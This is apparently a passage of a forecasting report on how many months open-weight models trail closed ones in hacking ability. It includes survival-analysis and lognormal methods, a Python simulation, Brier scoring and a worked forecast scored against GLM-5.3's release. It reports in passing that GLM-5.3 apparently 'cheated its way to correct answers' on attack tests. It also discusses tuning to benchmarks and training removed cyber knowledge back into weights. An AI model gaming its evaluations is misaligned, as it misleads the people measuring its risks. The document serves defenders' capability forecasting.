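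AISI concludes from these results that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind. That estimate fits GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek V4-Pro must be more than seven months behind on the long intrusion. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The distinction matters for a forecast because an attacker with some experience could help a model past a planning failure, and the lag would then be closer to four months.

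In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The narrow-task lags of 4 and 5 months are below that range, so the gap in short hacking skills probably narrowed. But this compares only two models with a range for which AISI has published no details.

AISI also warns that its result does not predict how fast open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, these two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 was still far behind them in CAISI's tests. On a public test of exploit building, it reached 21% of the milestones, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

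### Abilities that nobody has matched yet

Averaging only the completed waits for open-weight models to catch up makes the lag look too short, because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished. When AISI published its study, open-weight models had already gone three months without matching Mythos Preview, but an average of completed waits could not include that gap. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate also left out unfinished waits, because it covered only scores that open-weight models had already reached.

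Forecasters can use survival analysis to estimate how long open-weight models take to catch up when some records are still unmatched. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Suppose closed developers have set eight records. Open-weight models matched five of them, after 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 months. The other three are still unmatched after 2, 5 and 7 months. The five completed waits average 5.2 months, and only one lasted longer than six months.

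The Kaplan–Meier method uses the unfinished waits for as long as they have lasted. The share of records still unmatched after $t$ months is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of records matched at month $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that had lasted that long without a match.

| Month | Records still waiting | Matched | Share still unmatched |
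|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 71% × 4/5 = 57% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 57% × 2/3 = 38% |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The record that has stood for two months so far drops out before the first row. The one that has stood for five months is counted through month 5 and then drops out, so only three remain at month 6. Including these two unfinished waits raises the median wait from five months to six, and the chance that a record stands for more than six months from 20% to 38%. A defender who used only the completed waits would underestimate the chance of having more than six months to prepare.

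The table can also be used to forecast how much longer an existing lead will last. If no open-weight model has matched a closed model after five months, the chance that the closed model's lead lasts beyond six months is 38/57, or about two thirds.

The last row is based on a single record, so the method shows very little about long waits. It also assumes that the unfinished waits are otherwise typical. If Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, its wait may be longer than the earlier records suggest. One strong open-weight release can also match several records on the same day, so eight records contain less information than eight independent events. One remedy is to group the records by the release that matched them before calculating an error range.

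The 17-benchmark study handles gaps that are still open differently, by assigning each gap to the date an open-weight model closed it. This makes recent results comparable with those from earlier years. However, the results measure how long recently closed gaps lasted, while a forecaster wants to know how long today's gaps will last.

### Private models, public tests and bad hosting

Closed developers have their models before anyone else sees them. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They guess that Anthropic's Mythos was ready in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use Fable 5. Adding those 114 days to Ergo's 175 gives a lag of more than nine months from the end of training.

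The right start date depends on the purpose. Someone comparing the skill of laboratories should count from the end of training. Defenders can't prepare for a model they have never heard of, so their buffer starts when the developer tells them about it or gives them access.

Tuning to public tests makes the lag look shorter than it is. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public test of software repair, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and GLM-5.2 was also clearly behind the older Opus 4.6. PortBench tasks involve rewriting a program in another language, so part of the difference may come from the type of task. But Z.ai could not have trained on those questions, and the drop is hard to explain without some tuning to public tests. Cloutier and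 colleagues note that a developer can easily do this by building training exercises that closely resemble a public test.

Some errors exaggerate the lag instead. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use an open-weight model hosted by another company rather than the developer's own service. If that company has set the model up badly, the model scores lower. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published results, so bad hosting can't explain the PortBench gap. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so an outsider who doesn't know such details can easily underrate a model.

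Private tests have weaknesses too. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and closed developers may have seen questions from the ARC-AGI tests when their models took them. The first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early. The 8-to-10-month figure may therefore be somewhat too high, though only large errors would bring it down to the figure from public tests.

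### What sets the length of the lag

Once a laboratory sells a model, others can study it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeated cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and the rest work out how. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, speeds this up. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) attributes much of the followers' success to distillation. But Lambert expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts at tasks. If distillation still matters a lot, restricting a model to selected partners should lengthen the lag, because followers can't collect its answers.

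Followers also learn from each other. Lambert points out that Chinese labs openly build on their rivals' published work, while in Silicon Valley ideas spread mostly through private conversation.

Followers catch up sooner than their computing budgets suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a follower with $1/k$ of the leader's training computation catches up after $\ln k/\ln 6$ years. Epoch AI's rough figures imply that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which gives a predicted lag of 16 months. But Kimi K2.5 came within 2 ECI points of GPT-5, well inside the margin of error, in under six months. Distillation and borrowed methods are likely reasons for the difference, though tuning to tests may account for some of it.

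The lag also depends on whether a few companies publish their models' weights. Meta used to release the weights of its best models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, while Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model from the same month, scored 151.6. At the recent pace of progress, that difference amounts to about three months. Alibaba, another major publisher of open weights, also keeps some of its Qwen models closed.

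The lag would grow if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their weights. On 3 December 2026, their best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American one was 177 days behind. Governments can also restrict open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. The same report lists some models under "weights promised, not shipped", so it is better to count a model as open from the date its weights can be downloaded than from the date it is announced.

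### Publishing a model without one ability

A developer can also try to withhold one ability from a model it publishes, for instance by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose this lowers a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and the developer's previous model scored 30%.

The developer has then given up a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model and published the rest. The new model fails twice as often as it would have without the removal, which hinders an attacker who needs many steps to succeed in a row but makes little difference to one who can try again. In practice, removal might also leave much of the ability in place, since building an exploit draws on the same knowledge as finding and fixing bugs. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay closest to closed ones in coding, because public code is plentiful and software can check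 the results.

People who download the weights can also try to train the missing knowledge back in. This should be harder than removing refusals, because they need suitable training material, not just a way to make the model comply.

Because developers can make such choices, a forecaster should be wary of assuming that the lag in general ability also applies to a specific dangerous capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability, but its lag in hacking could be longer or shorter, and only a hacking test can measure it.

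### Whether the lag is shrinking

Researchers disagree about how the lag between closed and open-weight models is changing. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They conclude that the lag halves with every era. It was 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, it was 4.8 months for Opus 4.5 and 6 months for GPT-5.2. Only the Opus 4.5 figure is close to half the earlier lag, and three eras are very few points for a trend. Closed developers have also sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, so about three newer ones had appeared by the time an open-weight model matched Opus 4.5.

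Lambert sees a steady gap of about six months and expects 6 to 9 months to remain normal. In the 17-benchmark study, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's averages rose from 3.5 months to 4, but they cover different periods and use different methods, and 4 months is well within the earlier interval.

Extrapolating a trend in the lag is risky because followers can copy only what the leaders have already done, so open-weight progress should slow as the gap closes. In June 2026 Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on an Artificial Analysis index and, half in jest, projected that it would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index. In Mozilla's figures, open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed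 models in the length of task they can complete, but that length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued, and later if their progress slowed.

A constant lag between closed and open-weight models is a safer default than a shrinking one. For hacking, six or seven months is a reasonable central estimate, and four and ten months are plausible alternatives. A forecaster should have a specific reason to depart from the central estimate, such as an unusually large jump by a closed model or a major developer's decision to stop publishing.

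### The longer wait for a home computer

The lags so far are for open-weight models of any size, most of which need rented servers. Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on one gaming card trail the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months. The open-weight lag is also measured from the closed frontier, so adding the two would overstate the delay. One example from Epoch AI's data is LG's EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

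A newer forecast implies a much longer wait. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects models that run on a home graphics card to match GLM-5.2 about 18 months after mid-2026. GLM-5.2 was already four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, so the total lag would be 22 to 25 months. This forecast and Epoch AI's shorter estimate could both be right, because Epoch AI's tests consist largely of short questions, on which small models do well, while GLM-5.2's main strength is long work with tools. For an ability such as building exploits, one to two years after the closed model is probably a better starting estimate than 6 to 12 months.

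## How to combine the estimates into a dated forecast

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners. Published lags and price trends are enough to forecast how long the model's hacking ability would take to spread beyond those partners. This worked forecast starts from what was public that day and uses later evidence mainly to check or update it.

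### Deciding what counts as a match

The question is when an open-weight model will build end-to-end exploits at a level similar to Claude Mythos Preview's. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. A forecaster could count an open-weight model as similar if it builds at least 90 working exploits under the same conditions.

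This test covers one component of one browser, so it is only a stand-in for a complete attack. Anthropic also controls it, so an equivalent result from an outside tester such as AISI should count too. The tests Cheng and colleagues published six weeks later would have been a better choice because they were designed to measure exploit-building.

The question has to be about building exploits, because finding flaws is easier and might already be cheap and widely available. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, notes that the security company Aisle replicated Anthropic's finds with older, cheaper, public models.

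The release lag ends on the day the weights can be downloaded, even if the test result comes months later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the time an attacker needs to get an adequate substitute by any route, and both from an actual attack.

### What was known on 7 April

Four estimates of the lag were public:

| Source | Date | Lag | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
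| Epoch AI | 30 October 2025 | 3 months | General ability |
| AISI | 18 December 2025 | 4 months | Artificial Analysis' index of general ability |
| AISI | 18 December 2025 | 8 months | METR's time horizons |
| Lyptus Research | By 6 April 2026 | 5.7 months | Hacking |

Only the last is about hacking. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 hacking tasks, and ten security professionals calibrated how long each would take a human expert. The best closed models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert just over three hours. GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind them. Separately, the study found that time horizons had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Clark (2026) quoted the results in *Import AI 452* on 6 April, so a forecaster could have had them with a day to spare.

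The Lyptus figure comes from a single open-weight model, and it may depend on how many tokens the models could use. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag. The forecast question should therefore specify a token budget.

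AISI took its two figures from other groups' data. It calls the 8-month figure an upper bound, although some closed models in its charts were still unmatched. Building an exploit is a long task, so the two higher figures seem more relevant here.

### From four figures to a range of dates

A lag can't be negative, and it can be much longer than usual more easily than much shorter. A lognormal distribution has this shape. It treats the logarithm of the lag as normally distributed, so a forecaster has to choose only a median $m$ and a log standard deviation $s$. The 80% range is then

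$$m\,e^{-1.28s} \quad\text{to}\quad m\,e^{1.28s}.$$

A median of 6 months is a reasonable compromise between the geometric mean of all four figures (4.8 months) and that of the two higher ones (6.8 months). The logarithms of the four figures have a standard deviation of about 0.43, so $s = 0.42$ is a natural starting value. These values give an 80% range of 3.5 to 10.3 months, or late July 2026 to mid-February 2027, with a median date of 7 October 2026.

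That range is probably too narrow, because the published figures describe typical gaps and individual waits vary more. Epoch AI counts GPT-4 as unmatched for about 14 months, but a wait that long has only a 2% chance under this distribution. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

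### Adding the fall in price

Suppose the reader also wants to know when the ability will be ten times cheaper. At 5-fold to 13-fold a year, a tenfold fall takes about 17 to 11 months. (The 13-fold rate comes from research published later in 2026. The 5- to 10-fold range available in April would have given 17 to 12 months.)

The forecast also depends on the starting price. Carlini and colleagues report that about a thousand runs searching the OpenBSD operating system for flaws cost under $20,000 in total, while the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50. They note that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. The cost of the full search is the better guide to what a buyer must be ready to spend, although that search also produced several dozen other findings. Using one figure in place of the other would shift a forecast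 date by 2.3 to 3.7 years.

A spreadsheet can combine the two steps:

1. Draw a random number $z$ from the standard normal distribution and compute the lag, $L = 6e^{0.42z}$ months.
2. Draw a yearly price fall $r$ between 5-fold and 13-fold, with all values equally likely on a log scale.
3. Compute the time for a tenfold fall, $D = 12\ln 10/\ln r$ months.
4. Add $L$ and $D$.
5. Repeat this many thousands of times, sort the totals and read off the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

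The median total is just under 20 months, which gives a forecast date of late November 2027. The 80% range is 16 to 24 months, or August 2027 to April 2028. Adding the ends of the two ranges would give 14 to 27 months, which is too wide for an 80% range because a very short lag rarely coincides with a very fast price fall.

### Counting the same progress twice

Adding the steps is correct for forecasting a tenfold fall from the open-weight model's own first-day price, but not for forecasting a fall to a tenth of Mythos Preview's launch price, because the ability also gets cheaper before the open-weight model is released. In six months the trend alone cuts the price by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6, so a forecaster who then adds the time for the full tenfold fall counts those months twice.

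If the open-weight model arrives at the price the trend predicts, the target date is the later of the two dates:

$$T = \max(L, D).$$

| Open-weight model's price on arrival | Median wait for a tenth of the launch price | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| The same as Mythos Preview's at launch | 20 months | 16 to 24 months |
| On the general price trend | 13 months | 11 to 16 months |
| At least ten times cheaper | 6 months | 3.5 to 10 months |

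The choice of row matters more than the choice between 5-fold and 13-fold. Later evidence suggests the first row is a poor default. In AISI's July 2026 tests, GLM-5.2's 2.5-fold saving per solved task slightly exceeded the 1.7- to 2.4-fold saving expected from the trend over four months, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's 45-fold saving was already past the tenfold threshold. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

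### Widening the range

Prices don't fall at a steady rate. With the yearly volatility of 1.0 assumed earlier for AI prices, the 80% range for the time a tenfold fall takes is 7 to 24 months, and the 80% range for the sum of the two steps grows to 13 to 31 months. A lognormal distribution with a median of 13.2 months and a log standard deviation of 0.47 describes the time for the tenfold fall well.

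The two steps are also correlated. A shortage of chips, for example, would both delay the followers and keep prices up. To include this, a forecaster can replace $z_2$, the random number used for the price step, with $0.5z_1 + 0.87z_2$, where $z_1$ is the random number used for the lag. This gives a correlation of 0.5 and slightly widens the range for the sum, to 12–33 months. The correlation could also be negative, since an open-weight model that arrives late has had more time to become cheap.

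A bigger problem is that Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the model gained about 8 points over Opus 4.6 in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's highest estimate of the speed-up, 4.28-fold, would make those two months equal to more than eight months of earlier progress. Mythos Preview was therefore roughly four to seven months ahead of the earlier trend in general ability. Epoch AI later put it about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking.

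If followers keep improving at their old pace, they have to make up those extra months as well as the usual lag, but if they can copy the advance quickly, only the usual lag applies. Nobody could know in April which would happen, so it makes sense to simulate both, for example by giving the usual lag two thirds of the weight and a slower scenario, with a median of 12 months, one third.

Release policy is harder to quantify because averages of past lags don't include a world in which publication stops. A forecaster can assign, say, 5% to no match within several years and reduce the probabilities of the other two scenarios proportionally, which gives weights of about 63%, 32% and 5%.

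| Chance of a match by | Original forecast | Widened forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2026 | 5% | 3% |
| 7 October 2026 | 50% | 33% |
| 7 January 2027 | 83% | 61% |
| 7 April 2027 | 95% | 76% |
| 7 October 2027 | Over 99% | 89% |

The median moves from early October to late November 2026, and the 80% range now runs from early August 2026 to late October 2027. The weights are judgments, and readers can easily substitute their own, but the range clearly needs some widening. Six days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) quoted an interviewee, Lindner, who expected China to have an equivalent in five or six months and an open-source version "within a year or two". The original forecast gives only a 5% chance of a wait longer than a year, which is hard to defend when informed people considered such a wait likely.

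This short Python program runs the widened forecast for both questions:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
n = 100_000
lag = 6 * np.exp(0.42 * rng.standard_normal(n))
u = rng.random(n)
lag = np.where(u < 0.633, lag, 2 * lag)    # slower copying
lag = np.where(u < 0.95, lag, np.inf)      # no release
price = 13.2 * np.exp(0.47 * rng.standard_normal(n))
both = np.maximum(lag, price)
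print(np.percentile(lag, [10, 50, 90]))
print(np.percentile(both, [10, 50, 90]))
```

The second line of output is the time until an open-weight model can do the work at a tenth of Mythos Preview's launch price, assuming that its arrival follows the price trend. The median is about 15 months (July 2027), and the 80% range is 8.5 to 29 months (December 2026 to September 2028).

### Updating as models appear

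Time that passes without a match is evidence for a later date. In the widened forecast, a wait of more than six months has a 50% chance under the usual lag and a 95% chance under slower copying. If no match has appeared by 7 October 2026, the forecaster can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each scenario's weight by the chance of that outcome under the scenario, then rescaling the weights to add up to 100%. The usual lag falls from 63% to 47%, slower copying rises from 32% to 45%, and the median date moves from November 2026 to early February 2027. Continuing to forecast a match "six months from now" would move the date far too much.

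Models that fall short are also informative. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of complete exploit development. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24%, but closed models were still well ahead. If a forecaster thinks such a result is twice as likely under slow copying as under the usual lag, the odds in favour of the usual lag drop from 2:1 to even. A low score in July also makes a match in August less likely, so the forecaster should not treat the lack of a match in August as fully independent evidence.

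New studies of the lag justify a smaller adjustment. AISI's July 2026 study gives a range of 4 to 7 months, with a geometric midpoint of 5.3. A forecaster who trusts that study as much as all the April evidence together can average the logarithms of 6 and 5.3, which gives a new median of 5.6 months for the usual lag. A forecaster who started from 6 months should not also subtract the narrowing since 2025 that AISI reported. In November, *SoK* (2026) found a lag of about 8 months across twelve security benchmarks, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0, which would raise the median again. Studies that test the same few models share errors, so five of them provide much less evidence than five independent ones.

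None of these studies measures how quickly followers copy a jump as large as Mythos Preview, so they should change the median estimate of the usual lag but only slightly change the probability given to slower copying.

### Scoring the forecast

A forecaster should decide on the scoring rule before the answer is known. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

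$$\text{Brier} = (p-o)^2.$$

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty. If the forecaster really believes the chance is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It also rewards honest reporting, and lower is again better (some authors leave out the minus sign, so higher is better). It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and a forecaster who gave the actual outcome zero probability gets an infinitely bad score.

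For a match by 7 January 2027, the two forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 83% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.77 |
| Widened, 61% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

Scoring a dated forecast at only one cut-off date ignores most of the information in it. Averaging the Brier scores for all five dates in the earlier table uses more of that information and gives credit for being nearly right. If a match appears in September 2026, in line with the usual pattern, the original forecast scores 0.06 and the widened one 0.13 (lower is better). If a match takes until June 2027, longer than the usual pattern suggests, the original scores 0.37 and the widened one 0.21.

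Whether a forecast came true can also depend on who judges it. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, and whether it matches Mythos Preview depends on the test. Even when the answer is clear, the score on a single forecast is mostly luck. A forecaster learns more by making the same kind of forecast for ten or twenty abilities and checking whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

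## How forecasts of AI's spread have turned out

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model that some testers consider a match for Claude Mythos Preview. This makes it possible to score the April forecast, whose median date was early October in the original version and late November in the widened one. The score depends on whether GLM-5.3 is a match, and testers disagree about that. Some predictions that other people made in the same months have also reached their target dates.

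The April forecast is a hindcast, made later from inputs that were public in April. Knowledge of what happened afterward could still have influenced choices such as the six-month median, so the hindcast deserves less credit than a forecast actually published in April.

### A near miss in July

The first serious candidate was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July and planned to offer for download by 27 July. The British and American government institutes tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

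In one test, "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

The other test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns partial credit for milestones on the way to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, all from the earlier milestones, because it never achieved arbitrary code execution. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

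Kimi K3 did not match Mythos Preview by any reasonable definition, although the test was small. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes also had to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

A forecaster could easily have read too much into Kimi K3's low score. When several developers are trying to catch up, the wait ends with the first success, so one developer's failure should shift the forecast only a little. Under the widened forecast, a model still unmatched on 23 July had a 29% chance of being matched by 7 October. If the forecaster treated Kimi K3's score as twice as likely under slow copying as under the usual lag, the chance fell to 22%. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later. Kimi K3's score was good evidence about Moonshot but weak evidence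 about Z.ai, which had trained its model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### How good GLM-5.3 is

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, which puts their release at about 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after 7 April. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them.

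The results range from slightly better than a Mythos-class model to far behind the leaders:

| Who measured | What they measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 |
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced a working attack | 12% | Mythos, 14% |
| CAISI | Hacking ability | Best open-weight model so far | About four months behind leading American models |
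| Epoch AI | Index of hacking ability | 160 | Mythos Preview, 165 |
| Irregular | Simulated attacks with many stages | 3 of 13 completed | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a different set |

Anthropic makes the most direct comparison between forecast and outcome. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the company says it had expected other developers to build models like Mythos Preview, and that these models "have now arrived". AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the success rates, which differ by two percentage points. That difference means little unless the number of attempts was large. With 500 attempts for each model, for example, it would be about one standard error.

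Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues in the same article that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, so it has some interest in showing that the model is dangerous. It also has an interest in showing that its own model is better, which could bias the result in the opposite direction. The result fits reasonably well with what two government institutes found on ExploitBench.

One of them, Japan's AI Safety Institute, nearly reached the opposite conclusion. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testing software was also losing most of the model's earlier reasoning between steps.

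The institute changed three settings so that the model kept its reasoning, then tested both models again. GLM-5.3 now averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22. A forecaster who relied on the first results would have concluded that the newer model was much worse at hacking than the older one.

GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks in the Japanese test. That is a large advance on Kimi K3's zero, but about a third of the 20 that the best closed models averaged in July. The comparison is rough because the Japanese institute gave the model a single attempt at each task. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts and kept the best, which raised its average to about 9.8 points. Extra attempts can make a large difference. For example, a model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts at a task will succeed at least once in three attempts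 about 66% of the time.

GLM-5.3 looks weaker on long attacks. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave it 13 scenarios in which it had to plan an attack, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. This suggests that open-weight models could be as much as eight months behind closed ones on long attacks, though it doesn't mean GLM-5.3 is only as good as GPT-5.2.

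AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long intrusions. GLM-5.3 would be nearly as useful as Mythos Preview to an attacker who can plan an operation and needs help only with building exploits, but not to one who needs the model to run the whole operation.

### Four months, or six to seven

CAISI estimates a four-month lag, and Epoch AI estimates six to seven months. They probably disagree less about how good GLM-5.3 is than these figures suggest, because they measure the lag at different times.

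Epoch AI's index combines several hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

Closed models passed 160 around 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights came out 4.7 months later, in August. When Mantell and Stewart wrote on 23 October, another eight weeks had passed without a better open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 6.5 months. CAISI's figure of about four months roughly matches the earlier 4.7-month gap.

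People still disagree about whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. It scores 5 points lower on Epoch AI's index, so it is not a match by that measure, even though the lag formula gives a lag of 4.7 months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a 5-point difference may not be reliable.

### Scoring the April forecast

The answer to the April question changes with the definition of a match:

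| What counts as a match | First open-weight model | Wait | Chance of a match by then, original forecast | Widened forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on some flaw-finding tasks | GLM-5.2 | 2.3 months | 1% | 1% |
| A similar rate of working exploits | GLM-5.3 | 4.7 months | 28% | 18% |
| An equal score on Epoch AI's hacking index | None by 23 October | Over 6.5 months | 58% | 39% |

The first row is based on Cyber Security News' *China's New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection*, a weak source that describes only specific detection tasks. The article is also about finding flaws, which the April question was written to exclude.

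The second row is the fairest reading. The question was about building exploits at a similar level, and the suggested standard was half of Mythos Preview's count of working exploits. In Anthropic's September test, GLM-5.3 reached about 86% of Mythos's rate. A strict judge could refuse to count that result because the test was not a repeat of the Firefox test named in April. A judge who looked only at arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench could also refuse, since seven tasks are fewer than half of 20. But the question was meant to find out when people outside Anthropic's control would have an ability like this, and they had it by the end of August.

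On this reading the match came earlier than the median of either version, but well within both 80% ranges. An event with a forecast probability of 28% or 18% is not very surprising. The Brier scores (lower is better) for the two cut-off dates that have passed, 7 July and 7 October, are:

| | Original forecast | Widened forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 counts as a match | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 does not count | 0.13 | 0.05 |

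The original forecast gave exactly 50% to a match by 7 October, so it scores the same under either definition of a match. The widened forecast scores better or worse depending on the definition.

The definition also determines what forecasters should conclude about how fast followers copy a big advance, even if they start with the same model and see the same events. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, the widened forecast's weight on slower copying falls from 32% to 5%, because a match after 4.7 months is about ten times as likely under the usual lag as under slower copying. If it doesn't count and the question was still open on 23 October, that weight rises to 48%.

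The evidence suggests that the ability to build exploits is copied quickly. AISI measured a range of 4 to 7 months on earlier models and cautioned that it did not predict how soon anyone would match Mythos Preview, but the actual wait fell within that range. This is a single case, and it involved one company's decision to train a model for hacking and publish the result.

The April forecast's other question, about price, is harder to score. Running GLM-5.3 on 41 tasks in the Japanese test cost an estimated $679, or about $97 for each case of arbitrary code execution. A forecaster would need Mythos Preview's costs on the same tasks to check whether this is a tenth of that model's launch price.

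### What other people predicted

In April, Alex Stamos estimated that open-weight models would catch up in finding bugs in about six months. If he meant catching up with the closed models of April, the estimate was good, and slightly cautious. GLM-5.3 found flaws better than Fable 5 after less than five months, according to Z.ai's own CyberGym figures, though Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score. If he meant the closed models of October, the estimate was wrong, because GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind the leaders on Epoch AI's hacking index that month.

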